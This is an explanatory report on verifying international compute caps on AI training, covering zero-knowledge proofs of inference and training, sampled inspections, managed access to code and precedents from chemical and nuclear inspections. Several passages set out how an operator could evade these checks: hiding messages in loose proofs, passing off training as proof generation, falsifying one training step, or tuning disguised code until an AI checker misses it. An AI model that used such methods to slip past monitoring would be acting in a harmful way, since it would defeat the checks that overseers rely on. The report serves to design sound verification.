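Suppose a customer has a red ball and a green ball and wants to convince a color-blind inspector that the colors differ, without saying which ball is red. The inspector holds one in each hand, hides them, either swaps them or leaves them, and shows them again. The customer says whether they were swapped. If the balls were the same color, the customer could only guess, and twenty correct guesses in a row would happen about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers, the inspector is almost certain that the colors differ but still can't tell which ball is red.

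Proofs about AI models also rely on surprise questions. The prover records every intermediate number in the calculation and the equations that connect them. In a simplified version, it combines the errors in a million equations into one curve, which is zero everywhere if every equation holds but at fewer than a million points if even one fails.

The prover commits to its numbers, then must show the curve's value at a random point. With 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible points, a false proof would pass about once in 18 trillion attempts. The prover can calculate the random point from the commitment, so the inspector doesn't need to be present to supply it. Random numbers mixed into the calculation keep the revealed values from disclosing anything about the prover's numbers.

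### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a prototype meant mainly to let customers check which model answered them, since a routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper one. Anthropic adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with requirements to pace AI development.

The researchers tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and that one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. With one H100 and 24 processor cores, FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second, or a 1,024-token request about every nine seconds. Each proof is about 19 megabytes,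 and a single processor thread can check it in about 21 seconds.

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents a competing system, reports that a proof checks only one token of the reply by default. The proof shows that this token was the model's top choice after the preceding text. At nine seconds a token, one H100 would need more than an hour to prove a 500-token reply this way. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but with a looser test that would let an operator hide messages.

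FlashProve hides the weights from a customer who already has the prompt and the reply. For inspections, the proof would also have to hide the prompt and reply while showing that they match fingerprints recorded earlier. This seems to add little computing time. Solberg measured that proving one fingerprinting step, which covers 64 bytes, took about three millionths of a second when done in bulk.

### The baseline behind the overhead

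Pogorelec reports that FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time on average as ordinary inference with vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The vLLM baseline ran Maverick with 8-bit numbers on eight H100s. FlashProve's overhead is a big improvement on earlier systems. As recently as February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference.

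*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the baseline as prefill time, the time vLLM takes to process the prompt. Servers usually process prompt tokens much faster than they generate reply tokens, so the multiple would probably be lower for jobs with long replies if one proof covered the whole reply.

Song's main objection is that vLLM and FlashProve don't run the same calculation. Servers normally use floating-point numbers, which they round as they go, whereas FlashProve proves a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. A provider that serves the ordinary version may therefore be unable to prove an honest answer. Solberg reports that FlashProve's top choice of token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8 percent of positions in one set of texts and 9.4 percent in another. If mismatches were independent, a ten-token reply would have about a 50 percent chance of containing one even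 at the lower rate.

Operators could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to everyone, with some loss of quality. Solberg's whole-number versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on two standard tests. But inspectors would then be telling customers which version of their own models to run. Developers would also have to adapt the proving software to each new type of model, and customers who write their own programs could not use it without a lot of extra work.

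Solberg's system, Sable, proves whole replies, including the model's random choices and the point where it stops. For a model with 32 billion weights, it took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens on one GPU. The overhead depends on the baseline. Proving took 50 times as long as Solberg's whole-number server took for the same work, and about 90 times as long as a standard server using 8-bit numbers.

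### Proving only a sample

Inspectors don't need a proof of every answer. If they choose answers at random after the operator has committed to all of them, the extra cost is:

extra computing = share of outputs proved × overhead

| Outputs proved | Extra computing if a proof costs 90 times as much as the output |
|---|---|
| All | 9,000% |
| 1 in 100 | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |
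| 30,000 in a billion | 0.27% |

The last row is the daily sample opened in the sealed room in the earlier example. If every record were a 1,024-token request to Maverick, three or four H100s could prove the whole sample each day at FlashProve's speed. Computing power is therefore not the main obstacle to using proofs for sampled inference.

With proofs, the inspectorate's equipment would not need to process customers' prompts. Proofs would also suit confidential virtual machines, where the operator can't read the data, because the customer could make the proof instead. Somebody would still have to keep each prompt and answer until the inspectors had chosen their sample.

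The proofs must also really be zero-knowledge, and Sable's are not. Solberg warns that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. An inspectorate that requested 30,000 proofs a day for one model could have the model's weights within a day.

Song's system reduces the proving work differently, by proving random parts of each response. It also works with ordinary floating-point numbers by allowing small rounding errors. But at the default settings, a provider can do just under half of the work incorrectly on every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes 2,073 samples per response instead of 315, and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The default suits a customer who wants to know whether a provider has switched to a cheaper model, but it would leave an operator a lot of room for prohibited work.

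### Proofs of training

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than inference because it runs for a long time, often involves randomness, and builds each step on the last. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that every training step was correct from proofs that training had a particular property, such as producing a model with a certain score.

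*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves individual training steps, but only for an adapter, a small set of weights added to a model that otherwise stays fixed. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proves the score of a finished model and compares its results with those of Kaizen, an earlier system that proves full training steps.

| System | What it proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Each full training step | VGG-11, an image model with about 10 million weights | 882 seconds per step |
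| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | Each step of adapter training | Two sizes of adapter on a language model | 16.8 or 31.2 seconds per step |
| *zkLLMPoT* | The finished model's score | About 100 times as many weights as the largest earlier system it compares | 41 to 59 seconds in total |

At 16.8 seconds per step, proving a 10,000-step fine-tuning run would take about two days. A software firm adapting a small medical model might accept that.

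*zkLLMPoT* is the fastest for large models, but it can't help check whether a developer has stayed under a compute cap. The work of proving doesn't grow with the number of training steps because the proof doesn't cover them. Two developers could get equally valid proofs for models with the same score, even if one had used a hundred times as much computation.

To prove the size of a run from the training itself, a developer would have to prove that a known number of steps led from permitted starting weights to the finished model. Suppose that proving training took 90 times as much computing time as the training itself, the same ratio as for inference now. The 10,000-chip data center in the earlier example could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about three days, but the proof would occupy the whole site for about 260 days.

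Sampling doesn't solve this problem as easily as it does for inference. A developer could disguise a continued run as a new one by falsifying a single step, in which fresh weights turn into trained ones. If inspectors requested proofs of 300 random steps out of 100,000, they would have only a 0.3 percent chance of picking the false one.

For a compute cap, proving facts about the operator's records would take much less computation. The operator could make a commitment to the chip-hours of each job and prove that a model's jobs add up to less than the cap, without revealing the total. This takes a few thousand additions at most, and it would give inspectors the kind of yes-or-no answer described earlier. But if the operator recorded a job of 300,000 chip-hours as 30,000, the proof would still be valid. Inspectors would need separate evidence that the records were complete and correct, for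 example from power sensors.

### What a valid proof leaves out

Even if an operator proved every declared job, it could run other jobs on the same chips. Song writes that a proof shows that the provider has a record of a correct calculation, and is "not about which GPU executed what". The provider could have done the work on other chips or at another time. Lui therefore lists zero-knowledge proofs together with measures to account for undeclared computation.

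Proofs help inspectors confirm that declared jobs are genuine, but not rule out undeclared ones. A 1 percent gap in accounting for the 10,000-chip site's computation would still leave room for a prohibited run.

An operator could also hide the training of a model by claiming that the GPUs doing it were making proofs. If the operator proved one answer in 10,000, and each proof took 90 times as much computing as the answer, the proofs would take up to 0.9 percent of the site's ordinary computing. That is slightly more than a training run of 10²⁴ operations would need if spread over a year. Inspectors could ask the operator to make the proofs on a few separate machines, which would be easier to watch than chips scattered around the building.

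A valid proof also shows that a job took place, and its size can reveal how big the job was. One of Sable's proofs grows from about 135 to 346 mebibytes when the text lengthens from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens. Song's design uses a few standard sizes and releases proofs at fixed times to reveal less. If all of a model's proofs carry the same commitment to its weights, inspectors can still count its sampled requests and notice when a new model appears. Song also points out that if rounding differences sometimes prevent an honest provider from producing a proof, each failure reveals a little about the hidden calculation.

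The parties would also have to agree on what to prove. A proof that a committed model produced a committed answer could be valid even if the model was prohibited, so a rule allowing only approved models would require the proof to show that the model was on the approved list. The proof could show whether an answer had helped someone commit fraud only if the parties agreed on a program to judge this and included that program in the proof.

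They would then need to make sure the software checked the statement they had agreed on. FlashProve's developers used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol rejects false claims and keeps the weights hidden. But Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so people have to compare them by hand. Each side could do this before a treaty took effect and then check proofs on its own computers, without relying on chips or keys from the other side.

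## Supervised access to code and classified work

Machines could do most of the routine checking under a compute cap, but a person would occasionally have to read a customer's code. Older inspection treaties contain detailed rules for letting foreign inspectors into secret sites, and many of these rules would apply to a data center. They protect objects such as missiles better than ideas, because an inspector who has seen a new training method can remember it after leaving.

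### When a person has to look

Inspectors can't tell what set off an alarm in Kimpson's current monitor. Hidden training, ordinary training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 in the tests. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't establish a violation. The operator could often end the inquiry by producing the job's record or having the job rerun in a sealed room. If that didn't explain the alarm, someone would have to read the program.

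Inspectors also need people to label examples, because a recording of "permitted inference" is useless unless somebody has confirmed that the chip was running inference at the time.

Some code also requires human judgment. Suppose an engineering firm runs an airflow simulation containing a small neural network that adjusts its weights throughout the run. Under the MIRI draft treaty, any process that optimizes weights counts as training, including this one, but an inspector would have to find the relevant lines among thousands to recognize it.

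### Temporary code access

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes using reference recordings like Kimpson's to limit how often inspectors read code. An inspector reads the code of a common permitted workload, such as inference with a particular model on 128 H100s, and confirms that the chips are running it during the recording. Inspectors then ask for the code again only if the sensor readings drift from the recording or the operator introduces a new kind of workload.

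Inspectors would not normally need to see customers' data. A power sensor should record much the same signal whether a model is answering questions about sports or cybersecurity, so the operator can use harmless prompts for the recording. For a compute cap, inspectors would need to know how many weights the model has and whether the program changes them, but not their values.

If inspectors read the code on the operator's computer, they would find it hard to make a copy, but the operator could show them one program and run another. According to *Mechanisms*, nobody yet knows how much access inspectors would need to rule this out. On the inspectorate's computer, they could search the code with tools they trust, but the operator would worry that they had secretly kept a copy. The best compromise seems to be a computer that both sides have examined, which never leaves the building and has no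 network connection. Inspectors could use it to fingerprint the program and compare the result with a fingerprint taken when the job started.

Inspectors would then need to take away only the sensor recordings, a label for each, and the program's fingerprint. The code and any notes about it could stay behind. The MIRI draft already forbids inspectors from leaving with data or storage devices.

Inspectors would still leave with whatever they remembered. *Mechanisms* suggests that they might live on site for a time and have limited communication with their home country. If AI progress is fast, the secrets they have learned could be obsolete within months or a couple of years.

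*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes the thirty Americans who lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk under a 1987 treaty. For thirteen years, American inspectors watched every truck that left to make sure that none carried a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors can watch a gate without being experts in missile design, but they would have to understand training code to inspect it.

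Such people are expensive to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Few of those engineers would accept a lower salary and a year of restricted phone calls. Those who did might later work for a competitor of the company whose code they had read.

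### What chemical weapons inspectors may see

A country that suspects another of violating the ban on chemical weapons can demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the inspected state must provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival in the country. Under a procedure called managed access, it negotiates with the inspectors over how much they see, and it may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons.

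| What the inspected state may do | Data-center equivalent | How well it would work |
|---|---|---|
| Cover equipment and displays | Cover screens, labels and other customers' machines | Well, for counting chips or checking cables |
| Log off computers | Keep inspectors away from running systems | Badly, because the computers hold the evidence |
| Limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present | Let a program report only whether the code trains a model | Only for familiar kinds of code |
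| Have inspectors pick a share of the buildings at random | Have them pick a share of the programs | Well for common violations, badly for a single hidden run |
| In exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors | Let one inspector read the code | Fewer people learn the secret, but nobody can confirm the inspector's account |

A state that withholds an item from inspectors must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the item is irrelevant. The state might lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. In a data center, the operator could offer to rerun the job in a sealed room or let inspectors interview the engineer who wrote the program.

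Timing would be a bigger problem. Chemical production leaves equipment and residues, and within 12 hours of the inspectors' arrival the inspected state has to start recording vehicles leaving the site. An operator can delete a program in a second, so managed access to code would work only if the operator had already committed to a fingerprint of every program it ran and was required to keep the programs themselves.

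States have little experience of using these rules in a real dispute. BIS's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, an undated US government guide, notes that no challenge inspection had yet taken place anywhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that states tend not to request such inspections when the suspected state has a powerful ally. For AI, they propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. That would require sensors that produce far fewer false alarms than current ones.

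### Rules for keeping what inspectors learn secret

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, inspectors must ask only for what they need and must not record unrelated information they happen to see. Photographs and plans that they need only for one site can stay locked up there. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance.

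Staff may not disclose confidential information even after they leave, and they sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after their employment ends. If *Mechanisms* is right about how quickly training code becomes outdated, most of it would lose its value within those five years, but a patient's diagnosis would still be sensitive.

If an OPCW employee leaks information, the director-general must investigate and can discipline the employee. In serious cases, the director-general can also waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. However, the organization is not liable, and the annex has no procedure for compensating a company or a patient. Under the annex, the inspected state or the director-general decides what counts as confidential. A cloud customer under similar rules would depend on its host government to protect its code, and a foreign customer might have little influence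 over that government.

An AI treaty could fix some of this by letting customers mark their material as confidential and by setting money aside to compensate them. But a leak would be hard to prove. If a competitor adopts a similar training method six months after an inspection, it may have learned the method from the inspector or a departing employee, or worked it out independently.

### Managed access in nuclear inspections

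The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors once concentrated on declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons program in Iraq that they had almost entirely missed during annual visits to declared sites (Congressional Research Service, 2017). In 1997 the agency's members adopted the Model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places. By October 2017, 148 countries had signed a version of it.

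The protocol also lets states ask for managed access to protect commercially sensitive information, according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). These arrangements must not stop the agency from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that there is no undeclared activity. If the agency finds an inconsistency, it normally has to give the state a chance to explain before it asks for access. An operator whose chips had set off an alarm would benefit from the same rule, because many alarms would have ordinary explanations.

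Under the agency's standard safeguards agreement, inspectors can examine records, check the calibration of instruments and make their own measurements. If the state agrees, they can also install equipment and seals. They may not operate the facility or give orders to its staff, so they must ask the operator to do anything that requires touching the plant. The state can send escorts with the inspectors, as long as the escorts don't get in the way. In a data center, an inspector would similarly ask an engineer to open a file rather than type on the machine.

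The protocol allows instruments to send readings to the agency automatically, by satellite if necessary, with due regard for commercial secrets. Reading data-center sensors on site, as Baker and colleagues suggest, would be slower, but the host wouldn't have to worry that a transmission contained other data.

### Information barriers

Inspectors checking a nuclear warhead face a stricter limit, because a detailed measurement of its radiation could reveal its design. Engineers therefore put an information barrier between the detector and the inspector. This device processes the measurement inside a sealed case and displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

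The device can test for a property, such as whether the object contains plutonium, or compare the object with a template, which is a recording of a known warhead. Kimpson likens the reference recordings of permitted work to these templates and notes that the hard part of warhead inspection is showing that the template came from a real warhead.

Comparing code with a template is easy, because identical programs have the same fingerprint. It is much harder to test whether code has a particular property, such as whether it will ever change a model's weights. Computer scientists proved long ago that no automatic test can answer such questions correctly for every possible program. A device could still recognize familiar training programs and report "unclear" for the rest, but the unclear programs are the ones whose code inspectors wanted to read.

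### The listening devices in Iraq

The best-known failure of confidentiality happened in Iraq, where the United Nations set up an inspectorate called UNSCOM in 1991 to verify the destruction of chemical and biological weapons and missiles. TIME reported that the inspectors gradually turned from monitoring to spying to find material Iraq had hidden from them. One White House aide told the magazine, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq," though US officials insisted that they had never misused the inspectorate.

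Some of the intelligence had little to do with weapons inspections. According to press reports from January 1999 summarized by the Arms Control Association, the United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepted Iraqi communications that were relevant to disarmament and kept other material. According to a report that March, American technicians had hidden antennas in UNSCOM's monitoring equipment to listen to Iraqi commanders. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* adds that UNSCOM didn't know about the antennas and that US officials declined to comment directly. UNSCOM had already left Iraq before the March report, and the Washington Institute notes that the Security Council created a successor in December 1999.

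Secrecy agreements like the OPCW's would not have prevented this, because they bind the inspectorate's own staff, and the reported antennas belonged to a member state that was helping the inspectorate. In a data center, the host would need to examine everything inspectors brought in, including cables, and find out who had built it.

### Who inspects, and how often

Andersson Sundén and colleagues analyzed an Uppsala University database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In treaties between two countries, 95 percent of the mechanisms relied on inspectors from those countries. In treaties with more members, 47 percent relied on inspectors from an international organization. Those organizations also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

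A compute cap agreed only by the United States and China would therefore probably start with American and Chinese officials as the inspectors, and each government least wants the other's officials reading its companies' code. The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes citizens of both the accusing and the inspected state from the team for a challenge inspection. A treaty on AI could likewise reserve code reading for citizens of other countries and let American and Chinese officials count chips and check cables. Both governments would then have to trust inspectors from other countries to judge whether a program was training a model.

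The number of visits would be contentious too. Daley recalls in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the suspicious sites, and each visit was also a chance to spy. Neither number came from a technical calculation. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

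A quota on code reading would raise the same question. Suppose a country's data centers produce 20 alarms a year that nobody can explain from records, and a prohibited run caused one of them. If inspectors picked alarms at random, three visits would give them a 15 percent chance of finding the run, and seven would give them 35 percent. If better records reduced the unexplained alarms to five, three visits would give them a 60 percent chance, and seven would be enough to check every alarm. Spending on records and sensors could therefore make it easier to agree on a number. But Daley warns that better analysis also lets inspectors infer more from whatever they see, which could make the host less willing to admit them.

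### Why code is harder to shroud

Rules against copying protect weights fairly well, because nobody can memorize a terabyte of numbers, but they do little to protect methods. An idea that makes training 20 percent cheaper may be a single formula, which an expert could remember after one reading. Redacting the formula would protect the company, but inspectors then couldn't rule out that the redacted lines start a training run.

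The same code can also be legal or illegal depending on files that the inspector hasn't seen. For example, a program might load its starting weights from a location given in a settings file. The program starts a new model if that location holds random numbers, but it may be about to exceed a cap of 10²⁴ operations if the location holds a model whose training has already used 9 × 10²³. The harmless prompts in the temporary-access proposal have a related weakness, because a programmer could write code that trains only when it receives a certain input.

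Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This difference matters less under a compute cap, where inspectors only have to establish how much computation went into a model. The settings, starting weights and number of training steps are often more informative for that purpose than the clever parts of the code. An operator could show inspectors these details and hide much of the rest, provided that a sealed machine then ran the complete program and confirmed the figures.

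An AI system could do some of the reading. *Mechanisms* suggests that an AI system both sides trust could check complex facts and reveal only a short answer. Unlike a human inspector, the system could be erased afterwards. But the two sides would have to agree on a system, and a developer could keep adjusting disguised code until a similar system failed to detect it.

### Four ways to handle sensitive customers

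| Approach | What a cheater could exploit | What an honest customer would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt the work | Train a prohibited model under the exemption | Almost nothing |
| Move it to a separate facility | Train there, unless inspectors can limit the hardware from outside | The location and scale of its sensitive work |
| Use inspectors with security clearance | Reject every inspector who understands the code | Its methods, to people who will remember them |
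| Use only machines | Write code that the machine misjudges | Little, until the machine reports a problem that a person has to settle |

### Military and intelligence agencies

Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to regulate that work too, so the checks must be compatible with secrecy. Simply exempting secret work would defeat a low cap. With the example chips used earlier and 40 percent utilization, an agency with 1,000 exempt chips could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. A cap of 10²⁶ could tolerate an exemption of that size, because the same chips would need almost eight years to reach it.

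Separate facilities for classified work are more promising. *Mechanisms* advises governments not to put AI data centers inside sensitive military sites, where inspection would be much harder. A classified data center outside such a site could give inspectors access to the cables but not the code, so they could enforce the limits described earlier on connections between groups of chips.

The proposal's example is Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights. Each group of 128 chips would have to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second for ordinary training, but only about 85 kilobytes a second for inference. To account for much more efficient ways to train over slow links, *Mechanisms* suggests a limit of one megabit a second, with inspectors using cameras and visits to check the equipment. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so a switch would occasionally allow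 fast transfers, perhaps once every 48 hours.

This would stop large groups of chips from working together, but 128 of the example chips could reach 10²⁴ operations on their own in about 226 days. A cap that low would require smaller groups, such as 16 chips, which would take about five years to reach it. The agency could still run many models on 16 chips, but not the biggest ones.

Using inspectors with security clearance would work less well. A host government would probably not clear a rival's officials to read intelligence software, and the rival would not rely on inspectors who answered to the host. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states receive the name, nationality and rank of each proposed inspector and have 30 days to accept or reject them. A state could abuse such a right by rejecting everyone with experience in AI.

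Machine-only checks are therefore the remaining option for whatever the limits on hardware don't cover. If a check in a sealed room failed, the agency might refuse to let anyone see the code. The treaty could then require the agency to shut down the chips involved until it had explained the failure in some other way. This would burden an honest agency with a faulty chip, but less than revealing an intelligence program would.

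*Mechanisms* also describes cryptographic escrow, in which a state commits to a full set of encrypted records now and opens parts of it later. An agency could agree to open its training records after ten years, when the secrets matter less. Inspectors would learn of a violation far too late to stop it, so escrow could only supplement the other checks.

### Medical and other legally protected data

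Patient records are easier to protect than classified programs, because the code and the data can usually be separated. The medical software firm in the earlier example could show inspectors its program running on invented patient notes. If the inspectors needed to confirm a real job, a computer in a sealed room could rerun it on the original records without anyone reading them.

If protected data were exempt, a developer could mix some hospital records into its training data and claim that the whole run was confidential. The cap applies to the number of operations, which doesn't depend on what the text is about. Moving all medical work to special buildings would close this loophole, but it would put many hospitals' records in one place, where they would attract thieves.

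Human inspectors should rarely need access to patient data under a compute cap. If they did, their secrecy agreements alone would not give the hospital a legal right to show them the records. The firm would need permission under whatever laws and contracts apply to the data, and should settle this before renting the chips. Otherwise, it might have to choose between failing an inspection and breaking the law.

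A model fine-tuned on patient notes can sometimes reproduce passages from them, so inspectors should also treat the firm's model weights as patient data.

### Researchers with small jobs

University groups often run experimental code, which is more likely to set off an alarm than a company's standard chatbot. They also have few staff to deal with inspectors, and an unpublished method may be the most valuable thing they own.

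Size thresholds would spare most of them, though someone could link many small runs into a large one. Nuclear safeguards have a useful way of handling small holdings. Sites with no more than five "effective kilograms" get at most one routine inspection a year. The unit gives more weight to more dangerous material, so five effective kilograms could be five kilograms of plutonium or about three tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 percent. Under the Additional Protocol, states must still report the quantity, use and location of material exempted from safeguards.

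The safeguards agreement also covers shipments that are split into smaller ones. A state must give notice before it exports more than one effective kilogram, and successive shipments to the same country within three months count together. An AI treaty could similarly exempt individual small jobs but count together those that continue training the same model.

Small research jobs could therefore stay on the register while inspectors looked at only a few of them. If a group's code were due for inspection, the inspectorate could accept a commitment to the code and read the code itself after the group had published its results, unless the alarm pointed to a run near the cap. The delay should have a fixed limit, because it would give a cheater with a fake research project some extra time.

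Separate facilities would suit small groups if the computing were cheap. *Mechanisms* suggests tax incentives or subsidized shared computing to persuade universities and startups to move their chips into large data centers. The operators could then handle most of the records for them, and inspectors would have fewer buildings to visit.

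## What training-run metadata tells competitors

A competitor who learned only how many chips a developer had used to train a model, and for how long, could estimate the model's size, its training cost and when it would be ready. Inspectors need many of the same facts to check a compute cap. These facts are also easier to leak than weights or code, because an inspector can remember a handful of numbers.

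### From chip-hours to a model's size

Suppose an inspection log shows that one customer trained a model on 20,000 chips for 60 days. If each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second and utilization is 40 percent, then:

training compute = 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.18 million seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10²⁵ operations

The competitor can now use the developers' rule from earlier, usually written C = 6ND. C is the number of operations, N is the number of weights (also called parameters) and D is the number of training tokens. To find both N and D, the competitor has to guess the ratio between them. One well-known rule of thumb is that developers get the most from a fixed amount of compute with about 20 tokens per weight, which gives:

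4.1 × 10²⁵ = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²

From the log, a competitor could estimate that the model has about 590 billion weights and was trained on about 12 trillion tokens. The log also records 28.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $58 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Because a smaller model needs less computation for each answer, a competitor who knew the number of weights could also estimate how far the developer might cut its prices.

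An error in C causes a proportionally smaller error in N, because N scales with the square root of C. If utilization was 20 percent, N would fall to about 420 billion, and at 60 percent it would rise to about 720 billion.

### Assumptions that no longer hold

The 20-token rule comes from models that use all their weights for every token. Many recent models, such as Llama 4 Maverick, use only some of their weights for each token. For these models, N counts only the active weights, and developers may train on far more than 20 tokens per active weight. In the comments on backslashN's post about Anthropic's training compute, Vladimir_Nesov considers 60 and 120 tokens per active weight for a model with an eighth of its weights active.

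The competitor also has to guess how much of the 60 days went to pre-training, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* says pre-training took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act. Developers now use much more compute for later stages, including reinforcement learning, and for generating training data. They may also train with 8-bit numbers, which would roughly double the peak speed of chips like those in the example.

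| Competitor's assumptions | Active weights | Pre-training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per weight | 590 billion | 12 trillion |
| 60 tokens per weight | 340 billion | 20 trillion |
| 120 tokens per weight | 240 billion | 29 trillion |
| 60 tokens per weight, half the compute spent on reinforcement learning | 240 billion | 14 trillion |
| 60 tokens per weight, 8-bit numbers at twice the speed | 480 billion | 29 trillion |

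The original answer could therefore be about two and a half times too high for the active weights and far too low for the total. If 340 billion active weights are an eighth of the model, the whole model has 2.7 trillion weights. Nesov also thinks both OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing earlier training runs. If this run did so, the log covers only part of the model's training.

Nesov's estimates show how a competitor might narrow these possibilities. Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models had about 650 billion active weights and were trained on 120 tokens per active weight. That would be 78 trillion tokens and 3 × 10²⁶ operations. After Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, Nesov lowered the guess to about 450 billion active weights and 60 tokens per active weight, or 27 trillion tokens and 7.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Nesov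 also considered the profit margins that Anthropic probably earns on its models' answers.

The new guess may also be wrong. But Anthropic had disclosed only an upper limit, without naming the models it applied to, and that was enough for an outsider to revise several estimates at once.

### Dates, restarts and the mix of work

| Signal | What a competitor might infer | What else could explain it |
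|---|---|---|
| A large run starts or stops | When a new model may be ready | The run was an experiment, or the developer will keep the model for internal use |
| Frequent restarts | Hardware faults or unstable training | Planned changes to the settings |
| More reinforcement learning, less pre-training | A change of strategy | The next pre-training run is waiting for new chips |
| Different traffic between groups of chips | A new architecture, or a new way of dividing the model | The operator moved the job to other machines |
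| A developer appears on another operator's customer list | A new partnership, or trouble with the old one | A short-term shortage of chips |

The start of a training run is fairly easy to see, because power draw and network traffic jump when thousands of chips start together. Similar jumps may occur when the developer saves a copy of the weights, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A developer could disguise the start by adding servers gradually, which would slow the run slightly. However, this might draw inspectors' attention, because a cheater would use the same disguise.

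A model's existence can be a secret. In December 2026, Anthropic published a chart of its models' progress that included three unreleased ones, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released. Anthropic chose when to reveal these models, but with a live inspection log, competitors might have learned of them on the day training began.

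The chart plots pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzed OpenAI's data on 13 models and found that this loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded from the chart that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from the later stages of training, apart from one larger model. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement.

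A record of how a developer divided its chips between the stages could have shown that strategy while it was still under way. The later stages can greatly affect a model's abilities. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. On the same index, OpenAI's o3 scored 149 and GPT-4.5 scored 137, although GPT-4.5 had the better pre-training result. A competitor who saw OpenAI moving chips into reinforcement learning before o3 came out would have had a valuable hint about its strategy.

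Customer lists may reveal less about the biggest developers, because some of their partnerships are already public. Heim and colleagues cite announcements of OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google. Competitors would learn more about small developers and new arrangements. Usage records could also show a developer moving its work from one partner to another.

### What researchers have inferred from power and timing

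Detailed measurements can reveal facts about a model that don't appear in any log. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power draw of a consumer laptop graphics chip, an Nvidia GTX 1660 Ti, while it ran several small language models. Models with more layers drew more power, clearly enough to give some indication of their size. The paper also found that a hot chip draws extra power, which can make estimates of size wrong. Running a small model on one laptop chip is very different from running a frontier model on thousands of chips with other customers' jobs nearby.

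Measuring timing on shared equipment also reveals mostly general information. *CloakLM* (2026), which is about protecting weights from theft, says such methods reveal only coarse properties, like a model's size or architecture, and are much weaker than methods that recover the weights. But size and architecture are the facts a competitor would want from metadata.

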